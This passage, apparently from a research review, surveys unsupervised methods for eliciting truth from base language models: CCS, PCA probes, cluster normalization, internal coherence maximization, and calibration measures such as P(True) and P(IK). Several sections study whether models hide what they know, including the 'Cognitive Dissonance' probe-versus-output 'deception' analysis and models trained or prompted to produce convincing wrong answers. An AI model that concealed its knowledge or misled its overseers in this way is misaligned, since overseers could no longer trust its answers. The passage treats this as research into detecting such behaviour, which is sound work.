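Burns and colleagues' results suggest that the accuracy of CCS depends little on its requirement that truth obey the laws of probability. PCA on the differences within pairs, which ignores those laws, averaged 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. In GPT-J the figures were 60.8% and 61.7%. Scott Emmons pointed this out in 2023 and argued that CCS's accuracy comes mostly from the contrast pairs. The two halves of a pair are nearly identical except that one is true, so truth is often the largest difference left after normalization. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agreed on individual questions more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would.

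Schouten and Bloem removed each part of the loss in turn and refitted the probes to Llama-2-7B:

| Dataset | Full loss | Confidence term only | Consistency term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The term that expresses the logic of negation is nearly useless by itself. Along a direction in which the activations hardly vary, every statement gets a probability near 0.5, so the probabilities in each pair add up to 1 whether or not the direction tracks truth. The confidence term makes the probe favour directions in which the activations vary a lot, and truth is often one of these in the datasets used.

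Consistency still matters in some cases. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the full stop instead of the answer, PCA fell to 51% on cities and 56% on number comparisons, while CCS stayed at 98% and 92%. The largest difference within pairs at that position was evidently not truth. They concluded that a good direction is one along which the two halves of a pair cancel out relative to how much the activations vary. They turned this into an eigenvalue problem, which can be solved exactly. This method performed about as well as CCS and did not depend on a random starting point.

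### Removing distractions

It is odd that "Banana" can mislead a method based on contrast pairs. The word appears in both halves, so it should cancel out. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how it might survive. A model may also represent combinations of features, such as whether a prompt has exactly one of "positive" and "Banana". Here is an invented example of how such a feature could look after the usual normalization:

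| Added word | Activation with "positive" | Activation with "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | −1 | +1 |
| Shed | +1 | −1 |

The two halves of each pair have opposite values, as they would for truth. A probe that reads this direction is consistent and confident, but it separates "Banana" from "Shed". The normalization does not remove this direction because the −1 and +1 values in each column average to zero.

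Laurito and colleagues therefore average the two activations in each pair, cluster the averages, and normalize each cluster separately. If the "Banana" pairs form a cluster, their "positive" activations average −1, and subtracting that average removes the feature by leaving zero. The difference between true and false endings remains because the "positive" ending is right for some reviews in the cluster and wrong for others.

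They call this cluster normalization, and in Mistral-7B it gave these accuracies on the sentiment of film reviews:

| Planted feature | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |

They also found a weaker distraction effect than Farquhar and colleagues had. Only a few of the ordinary CCS probes in Mistral-7B followed Alice's stated opinion, but most did no better than chance at judging the review. In three models, they could not reproduce the effect of her implied opinion.

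Cluster normalization therefore handles planted words fairly well, but it doesn't solve the harder problem of determining whose knowledge the probe has found. On a set of claims that includes common misconceptions, CCS scored 66% with a plain prompt and 76% with the professor prompt. With cluster normalization, the scores were 65% and 76%. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish what the model knows from what a character it simulates would know.

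### Models trained to make mistakes

Another way to test these methods is to train a model to give wrong answers in a known context. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight base models from the Pythia, Llama-2 and Mistral families on each of 12 datasets. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained "Alice" and followed a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 25 + 13 = 38 and accepts 25 + 13 = 48.

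The main test fits a probe to Alice's easy questions and applies it to Bob's hard ones. Mallen and colleagues report how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance the probe recovers:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUROC} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor, 0.53 on average, comes from a probe fitted to Bob's answers, and the ceiling, 0.87, comes from one fitted to correct answers in Alice's prompts.

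| Method | Fitted to Alice's easy questions | Fitted to all questions |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA on the pairs | 54% | 36% |
| Logistic regression on the pairs, with labels | 75% | – |

CCS recovered some of the truth when the model's output was wrong, with an AUROC of about 0.71. It rarely switched to tracking the output instead. If it worked well on Alice's questions, it tended to work on Bob's too, whereas probes trained with labels on later layers sometimes reproduced Bob's mistakes.

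In the last column, however, including questions nobody can answer cut CCS's score from 54% to 15%. Being able to use such questions is the point of doing without labels. If only Alice's easy questions are usable, people can label them, and a probe trained with labels does better. The score may have dropped because mixing Alice's and Bob's prompts gives the search another prominent feature to find, as "Banana" and "Shed" did.

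CCS was also sensitive to wording. In Mistral-7B, it recovered 67% of the gap with a single prompt template. With a mixture of at least ten templates it recovered none of the gap, while logistic regression on the same pairs only fell from 87% to 83%. Ending every prompt with a question about whether the statement is factually correct raised CCS back to 52%.

These experiments provide little evidence about pretraining because the fine-tuning included correct answers, which may have made the truth easier to find. It is also unclear whether the models hold a correct belief when they answer as Bob. Cooney judges that most existing models trained to give false answers have this problem.

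### The evidence from base models

The strongest support for CCS in a base model comes from Schouten and Bloem's near-perfect scores on simple statements in Llama. These scores mean that truth, or something that coincides with it on those statements, is one of the most prominent differences between the two halves of a pair. GPT-J's 62% is much weaker evidence for this. The Chinchilla results show that this prominence is fragile, since one added word could outweigh the right answer.

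The loss does not determine what that "something" is. A probe that tracked likelihood would also satisfy it, because if "France" is a likely ending for a sentence about Paris, "Japan" is an unlikely one. Marks and Tegmark's results count against this explanation, since CCS probes also transferred from number comparisons to Spanish translations, and likelihood is a poor guide to which comparisons are true.

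It is harder to rule out that the probe tracks common belief instead of truth. People who think that breaking a mirror brings bad luck also reject the claim that it doesn't, so their beliefs are as consistent across negation as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect base models to represent the beliefs of many groups, since this helps to predict what those groups write. They doubt that stricter consistency tests would remove the problem. This doubt is also relevant to later methods that look for coherence across many statements. Training a probe without labels keeps out the labellers' beliefs, but the probe can still pick up beliefs that the model learned from its training text.

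## Recovering correct labels from a base model by coherence

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduces internal coherence maximization (ICM). The method takes a set of unlabelled claims and searches for the true-or-false labels that fit together best according to a base model. Unlike probes, which are used to find truth in a model's activations, ICM uses only the model's next-token probabilities.

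### Scoring a set of labels

For a set $D$ of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\bigl(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\bigr) - I(D)$$

The sum is the set's mutual predictability. For each term, ICM puts all the other claims and their labels in the prompt, adds claim $x_i$, and reads the probability of the label $y_i$. The penalty $I(D)$ counts contradictions under a simple rule, for example that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be correct. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 50.

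Here is an invented example with four claims, of which A and B contradict each other:

- A: 17 × 6 = 102
- B: 17 × 6 = 112
- C: 12 × 8 = 96
- D: 15 × 7 = 115

| Labels for A, B, C, D | Probability of each label given the other three | 50 × mutual predictability | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| False, True, False, True | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
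| False, True, True, False | 0.40 | −183.3 | 0 | −183.3 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 2 | −12.3 |

The correct labels in the top row score higher than the mixed ones in the third because a single concept, correct arithmetic, explains all four. The second row reverses every label and is just as systematic as the top row. It scores lower only because the model has already learned what "True" and "False" mean. CCS has no comparable way to distinguish a set of labels from its reverse.

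The bottom row scores highest, although it contains a contradiction. A model that has seen three claims labelled True tends to predict True for the fourth, and the penalty for the contradiction is too small to outweigh this. The penalty is 2 because the formula counts the contradictory pair once in each order. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

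### The search

A thousand claims have $2^{1000}$ possible sets of labels, so ICM can't try them all. It uses a version of simulated annealing, a search that accepts some changes for the worse early on and fewer later:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick a claim, which may already have a label. Unlabelled claims with logical links to labelled ones get priority.
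3. Give it whichever label the model finds more probable after reading the other labelled claims.
4. If the new label contradicts another, try every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keep the pair with the highest score.
5. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the score. Keep the new labels if $\Delta$ is positive, and otherwise keep them with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.
6. Lower the temperature $T$ and return to step 2.

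Suppose the search has labelled all four claims above True. The repair step would probably change B to False. When the search returns to D, the prompt shows two correct products labelled True and one incorrect product labelled False, so the model will tend to label D False too.

The temperature starts at 10 and falls to about 1.3 after 1,000 steps. The search therefore has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 at the start, and a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. It can return to any claim, so it can correct early mistakes. When Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

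### Results on Llama base models

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the base model on the labels it had produced, or put them in its prompt as examples, and tested it on new claims. Prompting without examples is called zero-shot prompting. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to judge solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K). They used the 70-billion version to judge answers to TruthfulQA questions, choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca), and guess which of two blog posts a man wrote.

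| Task | Zero-shot | CCS | GPT-4o's labels | Human labels | True labels | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 67.0% | 75.1% | – | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 63.0% | 81.9% | – | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 53.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% | – | 68.0% |
| Blog authors | about 65% | – | 77.0% | – | 80.5% | 79.7% |

On every task that had true labels, ICM came within about a point of the accuracy reached by training on them. On Alpaca it beat training on human labels, but those came from one annotator per example, while the test labels were the majority vote of four. On the blog authorship task, people were right only 60% of the time, so their labels could not have taught the model to reach 80%, as ICM did.

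In an experiment that concerns helpfulness more than truth, Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant performed as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

### Was the concept already there?

ICM receives the claims, a prompt with the words "True" and "False", and a consistency rule. If nothing in these reveals which claims are true, the model must have learned to separate true claims from false ones during pretraining. The errors in ICM's labels support this, because they evidently follow some pattern the model had already learned. Wen and colleagues made other sets of labels with the same accuracy but random errors, and Llama did substantially worse with those as examples than with ICM's labels.

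They also built a task on which ICM should fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and that poem was labeled as better. The prompt asked only which poem was better. Llama 70B could not have learned this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. ICM therefore doesn't recover arbitrary labels that the experimenters have in mind.

Another possible explanation is that ICM finds whatever distinction is most salient in the data, whether or not it is truth. In the poem experiment, the word "sun" divided every pair perfectly and ICM still failed to find it, so a regularity in the data is not enough for ICM to recover it. But one word in a poem is easy to overlook. A harder test would use a distinction that the model notices readily and that is independent of truth.

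The TruthfulQA result is weaker than it looks, because the consistency rule leaks information about the true labels. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues explain in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that ICM treats two answers to a question as consistent if they share a label exactly when their true labels match. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the dataset includes London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as wrong answers. The rule forces the model to label all four right or all four wrong. They can't all be the biggest, so the choice is easy even for a model that knows nothing about the cities. Removing the rule made TruthfulQA results only moderately worse, so the leak can't explain most of the gain. The style of the true answers may explain some of the rest.

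Llama may also have seen the benchmarks in pretraining. Wen and colleagues reply that its zero-shot accuracy was close to chance and that they changed the format of the questions. The low zero-shot accuracy is weak evidence against this, because ICM is meant to recover what zero-shot prompting misses, which could include memorized answers.

### How much of the search is necessary

Much simpler methods recover most of the gain. Shrivastava and colleagues put a few examples with random labels in the prompt, which closed 53–93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many examples with true labels. On Alpaca, one example with a random label came within a point of using true labels. Random labels don't indicate which answers are right, so the examples must have helped by showing the model the task.

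Part of the original gap may also come from a stray space at the end of Wen and colleagues' prompts. In Llama's training data, a space is rarely a separate token before a word. Llama continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but if the prompt ends in a space, it continues with a number. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy a little and accuracy with random labels more.

On GSM8K, random labels levelled off at about 61%, against 68% for true labels. Bootstrapping, in which the model labels some claims, uses those labels as examples for labelling more, and repeats, closed most of the remaining gap. Combined with a consistency rule, it closed 83–100% of the gap across the datasets, without any search for the highest score.

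Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results. They used the published code and hyperparameters that the original team confirmed, but label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Wen and colleagues report that one of them replicated their findings with separate code on the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model. The broader conclusion depends less on ICM because the simpler methods succeeded. If a few rounds of prompting nearly match true labels, the base model probably needed little help to distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones.

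Fine-tuning on true labels gained about 10 points when the training set grew from 2,000 examples to about 30,000, while the unsupervised methods gained less, stayed level or collapsed. Large labelled datasets probably teach the model something new, whereas small ones mostly bring out what it has already learned.

### Coherence as regularization

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

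$$\chi = \sum_n \log_2 P(y_n \mid x_n,\ \text{all earlier answers})$$

This is the log probability that the model assigns to the whole set. Its negative is roughly the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model, so a coherent set is one the model can compress well.

ICM predicts each label from all the others, not only from the earlier ones, and this can matter. For example, a model might give a 98% chance that "the moon landing was faked" and "the earth is flat" are both false, a 2% chance that both are true, and no chance that only one is true. Once either label is fixed, the other is certain. Mutual predictability is therefore zero, its maximum, both for the correct labels and for those of a conspiracy theorist who believes both claims. Coherence also depends on the probability of the first label, so it is −0.03 for the correct labels and −5.6 for the conspiracy theorist's.

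Regularization means penalizing complicated solutions so that a method doesn't overfit a small number of labels. Qiu and colleagues show that coherence can serve as such a penalty. If people check a random sample of $N$ answers, then with probability $1-\delta$ the accuracy of the whole set differs from the accuracy of the sample by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

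This comes to 0.45 for a set that takes 200 bits to write down, with 1,000 checked answers and $\delta = 0.05$. The guarantee is loose, but it tightens as coherence rises.

They then ask which model should supply the probabilities. Their main theorem gives a lower bound on accuracy that is highest when this model, the prior, is as close as possible to the distribution that the right answers come from. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest one available. The argument rests on several assumptions:

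- Some answers have been checked. For a search with no labels beyond those implicit in pretraining, Qiu and colleagues offer a conjecture and a heuristic argument.
- The order of the examples doesn't affect their joint probability. For prompts and fine-tuning this is only approximately true.
- $\delta$ is extremely small, so the theorem concerns the worst outcomes. Another method could do better in typical cases, and the paper doesn't compare them.
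- The pretrained model approximates the distribution of right answers.

The last assumption matters most here because it requires what people write to be close to the truth. Qiu and colleagues answer the objection that coherence could favour a conspiracy theory by arguing that such theories conflict with most of the training data and so score poorly. This answer is reasonable for fringe beliefs, but it fails for a superstition that most of the text repeats, because that superstition would fit most of the data and so be coherent.

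The experiments are preliminary. In one, the small model Qwen3-0.6B scored GPT-5's solutions to hard maths problems, some honest and some written to be wrong but convincing. When it scored the solutions one at a time, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities. But seeing solutions to related problems together raised the probabilities of the honest solutions more than those of the deceptive ones. This suggests that coherence can reveal errors that a weak judge would miss when looking at each solution alone, at least when a model was asked to write the errors.

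### When another concept is more salient

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran harder tests that the sun poem experiment did not include. They used Llama 3.1 base models and compared CCS, PCA and bootstrapping, among other methods. They left out ICM because it takes a lot of compute, so the bootstrapping results are the closest evidence of how ICM would perform.

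They planted features in GSM8K much as Farquhar and colleagues had done with film reviews. Each prompt showed a right and a wrong solution and had a professor endorse one of them at random. The endorsement lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense of one solution usually lowered it by less than 2.

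The most telling test used LIAR, a collection of political statements, without planting anything in the data. Each statement has a label for factual correctness and one for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except some combinations of PCA probes gave labels that matched political leaning better than factual correctness. This supports the rival explanation. A coherence score would also tend to favour leaning, because a few examples of left-wing and right-wing statements make the rest easy to sort, while knowing whether a claim about taxes is true helps little in judging a claim about crime. Wen, Ankner and colleagues had acknowledged in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a post on their method, that it gives people limited control over what the model learns.

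Unbalanced training data had mixed effects. On GSM8K, CCS and PCA did much worse when every training solution was correct, but as well as before or better when every one was wrong. Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods on sequences of computer commands, a few of which installed malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method had an AUROC above 0.75 except a probe fitted to Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" statements, which reached 0.87 in the 70B model but only 0.67 in the 8B model. That probe was fitted with labels, but only for number comparisons, and was not trained on the unbalanced data.

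Finally, in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no agreed truth value. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions, but the methods were about equally confident in both. CCS mainly separated maths from politics. Bootstrapping judged the maths well, but it labelled all the politically liberal answers as correct.

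## Whether a base model knows when it is right

Internal coherence maximization uses a base model's probabilities only to compare sets of labels, so it could work even if the probabilities were all too high. People would need to know whether the probabilities are calibrated to rely on a single answer.

Kadavath and colleagues tested this on four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Apart from a quick experiment with RLHF versions, whose poor calibration one adjustment largely repaired, they studied base models. They measured confidence in three ways:

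| Measurement | What the probability is about | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | Which of the listed answers is right | None |
| P(True) | Whether one proposed answer is right | None |
| P(IK), for "I know" | Whether the model will answer a question correctly | Fine-tuning of the whole model |

The results for lettered options and P(True) are direct evidence about what pretraining produces. The results for P(IK) show what a base model can learn about its own abilities from further training.

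### Lettered options

The prompt gives a question, lists the possible answers as (A), (B), (C) and so on, and ends with "Answer:". The model's confidence in an option is the probability it assigns to that option's letter. Kadavath and colleagues applied this method to all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, along with MMLU, TruthfulQA and tests of reading and logic.

The 52B model was well calibrated in this format, even on logic questions that were difficult for it. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and including five solved examples in the prompt improved it further. The models were not noticeably better calibrated on the BIG-bench tasks where they scored highest, so calibration was not simply a by-product of accuracy.

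Calibration was worse in BIG-bench's default format, where the model must write out the whole answer instead of a letter. Suppose a model is 90% sure that George Washington was the first US president, but would write "Washington" 30% of the time and "George Washington" 60% of the time. Both probabilities are well below its confidence in the answer. Using letters avoids this problem because there is only one way to write each letter.

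Replacing the last option with "none of the above" sharply lowered accuracy on MMLU and made calibration much worse. Even the 52B model gave this option too little probability, and 20 solved examples didn't help. A model can choose among concrete answers by working out which one fits best, but to choose "none of the above" it has to judge that even the best one is wrong. Good calibration on ordinary options could therefore come from ranking answers by plausibility, without judging whether each is true.

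A true-or-false version of the same tasks provides evidence against this explanation. Kadavath and colleagues showed the model one answer at a time, either the right one or a randomly chosen wrong one, and asked whether it was true. The 52B model was again well calibrated, except that it was overconfident when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. It could evidently judge an answer without seeing the alternatives, so the phrase "none of the above" may be part of the problem.

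### Why earlier models did badly

Two years earlier, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, had reached the opposite conclusion. They tested Google's T5, GPT-2 and BART, as well as UnifiedQA, a version of T5 fine-tuned to answer questions. On a group of multiple-choice datasets they found:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.7 billion | 27% | 0.244 |
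| BART | 0.4 billion | 30% | 0.225 |
| T5 | 3 billion | 31% | 0.231 |
| T5 | 11 billion | 36% | 0.206 |
| UnifiedQA | 3 billion | 77% | 0.095 |
| UnifiedQA | 11 billion | 82% | 0.067 |

On a harder set of questions, the smaller UnifiedQA model was 44% accurate and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.222. Most of its probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

The two studies scored answers differently. Jiang and colleagues also put lettered options in the prompt, but they used the probability of the answer's full text, which depends on its wording. In one example, the correct answer "devoted" had a probability of 0.04, while its paraphrase "dedicated" had 0.94. Still, wording probably explained only a small part of the calibration error. When Jiang and colleagues added up the probabilities of several paraphrases, the ECE of a UnifiedQA model that had been fine-tuned further fell from 0.144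 to 0.122 on the harder questions.

The models also differed in training and size. T5 learned to fill gaps in a text, so a question followed by its answer is unlike the text it learned to predict. UnifiedQA was fine-tuned to raise the probability of a single correct answer to each question, which may have pushed its probabilities to extremes. GPT-2 was an ordinary next-token predictor, but the version tested was smaller than the smallest Anthropic model and answered so few questions correctly that it may not have understood the task.

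The 2020 results don't contradict the later ones, because they include no large base model trained to predict the next token. As in the later results, calibration improved with size. Both T5 and UnifiedQA were better calibrated at 11 billion parameters than at 3 billion.

### P(True): judging its own answers

Most questions don't come with a list of options. For these, Kadavath and colleagues had the model produce an answer, then put that answer into a new prompt like this one:

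```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Proposed Answer: Sydney
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)" when asked whether a proposed answer is (A) true or (B) false. "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tests it on trivia, arithmetic, school maths problems, short Python programs and Lambada, a test in which the model supplies the missing last word of a passage.

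A model has more trouble judging its own answers than answers from other sources, because it only produces answers that it already rates as fairly plausible. Models of every size separated right answers from wrong ones more easily when a smaller model had written them.

Without solved examples from the task, the 52B model separated its right answers from its wrong ones well, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. It gave almost all of its arithmetic answers, right or wrong, a P(True) above 50%. Adding twenty examples to the prompt made P(True) reasonably well calibrated but improved its AUROC much less. The examples seem to have shown the model how to use the probability scale (calibration) rather than helped it tell right answers from wrong ones (truth tracking).

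P(True) also improved when the prompt listed five of the model's own answers to the question before asking whether one of them was true. The gain was large for short answers but smaller for programs and maths solutions. Some of it may have come from agreement between the answers, since a list with four "Canberra" answers and one "Sydney" gives a reason to doubt "Sydney".

With these methods, answers that the 52B model gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall. Kadavath and colleagues chart the two accuracies without giving exact figures. The gap between them widened as models grew, which they interpret as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

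The Brier scores are harder to interpret. Small models got nearly every programming problem wrong, and a model that is right 2% of the time can get an excellent Brier score of about 0.02 by giving every answer a P(True) of 2%.

P(True) also depends on what counts as true. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say". The two hardly differ for arithmetic and programs, but on trivia questions a model that had learned only which answers people accept would do just as well as one that had learned which answers are true.

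### P(IK): predicting success before answering

P(IK) is a prediction made from the question alone. Kadavath and colleagues trained it as follows:

1. Sample 30 answers to each question in a large trivia dataset and mark them.
2. Turn the marks into labels. If 20 answers are right and 10 are wrong, add 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know".
3. Add a new output to the model and fine-tune the whole model to predict these labels.

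The best prediction for that question is 67%, so the new output learns to estimate how often the model will be right. To compute AUROC for the 52B model, they counted a question as known if more than half of its sampled answers were right:

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
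| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions but carried over only partly to other tasks. After training on trivia alone, it ranked arithmetic questions very well but Lambada questions little better than chance. It was also too low for almost every Lambada question, so its Brier score there is worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% would get. GSM8K was not in either training set, so the rise from 0.624 to 0.752 shows that more varied training helps on a new task, though the model also went from mostly underconfident to overconfident on GSM8K.

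P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, changed with information in the prompt, although the training questions came without background material. The 52B model's P(IK) was 18% when it was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when the prompt began with an article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Useful hints raised P(IK) on maths problems more than misleading ones did, and hints meant for other problems lowered it.

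A high AUROC could simply mean that P(IK) detects which questions are hard for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained it in two 12B models, A and B, with different pretraining data. They then looked at trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly:

| Questions | Average P(IK) from A | Average P(IK) from B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is right (650 questions) | 0.463 | 0.409 |
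| Only B is right (826 questions) | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model was more confident on the questions it could answer itself, but only by about 6 percentage points. P(IK) therefore partly depends on the particular model, though much of what it measures may be how hard the questions are in general.

### Asking and probing

Probes on base models such as Llama and Mistral are often more accurate than the models' own answers. Some researchers have concluded from this that language models lie. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) looked for other explanations in two older base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J.

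One study queried each model by comparing the probabilities it gave to two possible answers, rescaled to add up to 1. The study also fitted a linear probe to the model's last-layer activations, using labelled questions from the same dataset. The datasets were BoolQ (yes-no questions), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false claims).

| Model | Method | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
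| GPT2-XL | Query | 61.8% | 76.1% | 51.1% |
| GPT2-XL | Probe | 62.9% | 78.8% | 63.5% |
| GPT-J | Query | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| GPT-J | Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |

One of their examples asks whether Sting is a police officer. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, so after rescaling the right answer has only 22%. Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of disagreement according to how confident each method is:

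- In confabulation, the query is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. It might give "no" 55%.
- In "deception", the query is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. It might give "no" 90%.
- In heterogeneity, the query and the probe do well on different questions, so one is often confident and right where the other is unsure.

Liu and colleagues put "deception" in quotation marks because this pattern, though a liar would produce it, doesn't show that the model intends to mislead.

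"Deception" was rare on BoolQ and SciQ, where the query was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. It was common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many confident errors. Both models' answers on CREAK were no more accurate than chance, so the prompt may have failed to get a meaningful answer. Liu and colleagues used one prompt for each dataset and think a better prompt would probably change the CREAK result substantially.

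Most of the probes' advantage came from better calibration. If a query assigns 95% probability to a wrong answer and the probe assigns 52% to the right one, the probe counts as correct, but this is little evidence that the model has hidden knowledge. The probes were also trained on many labelled examples, while the queries used none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, its answers beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but were 1.7 points worse on BoolQ.

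Combining the two methods gives another reason to doubt that the models were lying. A weighted average of query and probe was more accurate than the probe in four of the six cases, and for GPT-J on SciQ it raised accuracy from 88.6% to 90.5%. If the probe had recovered everything the model knew and the output had only concealed it, including the output in the average would not have helped. But these are small models with no training that rewards concealment, so the result may not hold for post-trained models.

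### Current open base models

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open base models, repeating the two measurements that need no training. They used MMLU, where each question has four options and one is right. For P(True), they asked the model about each option in turn rather than about answers it had written.

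| Base model | Accuracy | ECE, lettered options | ECE, P(True) | Brier score, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 0.066 | 0.191 | 0.193 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 0.057 | 0.027 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 0.043 | 0.164 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 0.040 | 0.133 | 0.142 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 0.062 | 0.021 | 0.188 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 0.103 | 0.043 | 0.180 |

These results confirm that base models are fairly well calibrated on lettered options. Calibration does not improve steadily with size in these models, since the larger Gemma model is worse calibrated than the smaller one and the two Qwen3 models are almost equal. The figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues computed ECE over all four options, while Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used only the most probable one.

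Some of the ECEs make the P(True) results look better than they are. A forecaster that gave every option a probability of 25% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. Gemma 3 4B has the lowest ECE in the table, but its Brier score is 0.188, so its P(True) is no more useful than a constant 25%.

Llama 3.1 8B has by far the worse ECE but seems to separate its right answers from its wrong ones better. If it could not separate them at all, its ECE of 0.191 would mean a Brier score of at least $0.1875 + 0.191^2 = 0.224$, but its actual score is 0.193. Only Llama 3.1 70B does well on both measures.

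When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues instead asked the base models to write their confidence as a percentage, the expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.17 and 0.52. A base model's token probabilities can therefore be a reasonable guide to whether it is right even when its stated confidence is not.

The probabilities a base model gives to lettered options are also a weaker guide to whether it is right on questions that require reasoning. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models on four multiple-choice datasets. Calibration error was substantially higher on maths problems and expert-level science questions than on MMLU. In this test, a base model has to choose a letter without first working through the problem, so it may have little basis for judging its answer. Müller and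 colleagues also criticise P(True), but they tested it only on post-trained models, where it was often close to 1 whether or not the answer was right, so their criticism doesn't apply to base models.

Calibration on free-form answers needs a different measure, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) studies this kind of calibration in base models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families.

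## Why next-token training calibrates whole answers

Base models give fairly well-calibrated probabilities to lettered options, which is not very surprising because pretraining rewards them for predicting single tokens. Calibration on whole answers is harder to explain, because the training objective does not refer to meaning. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple report in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that base models are usually calibrated on whole answers too, and they propose a reason.

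### Semantic confidence

Nakkiran and colleagues give a model five solved examples and a new question, then draw 50 answers using the model's own probabilities. They group the answers by meaning, and the share of the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. Here is an invented set of 50 answers to "What is the capital of France?":

| Meaning | Wordings | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
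| Paris | "Paris" (20), "It's Paris" (9), "The capital of France is Paris" (6) | 35 | 70% |
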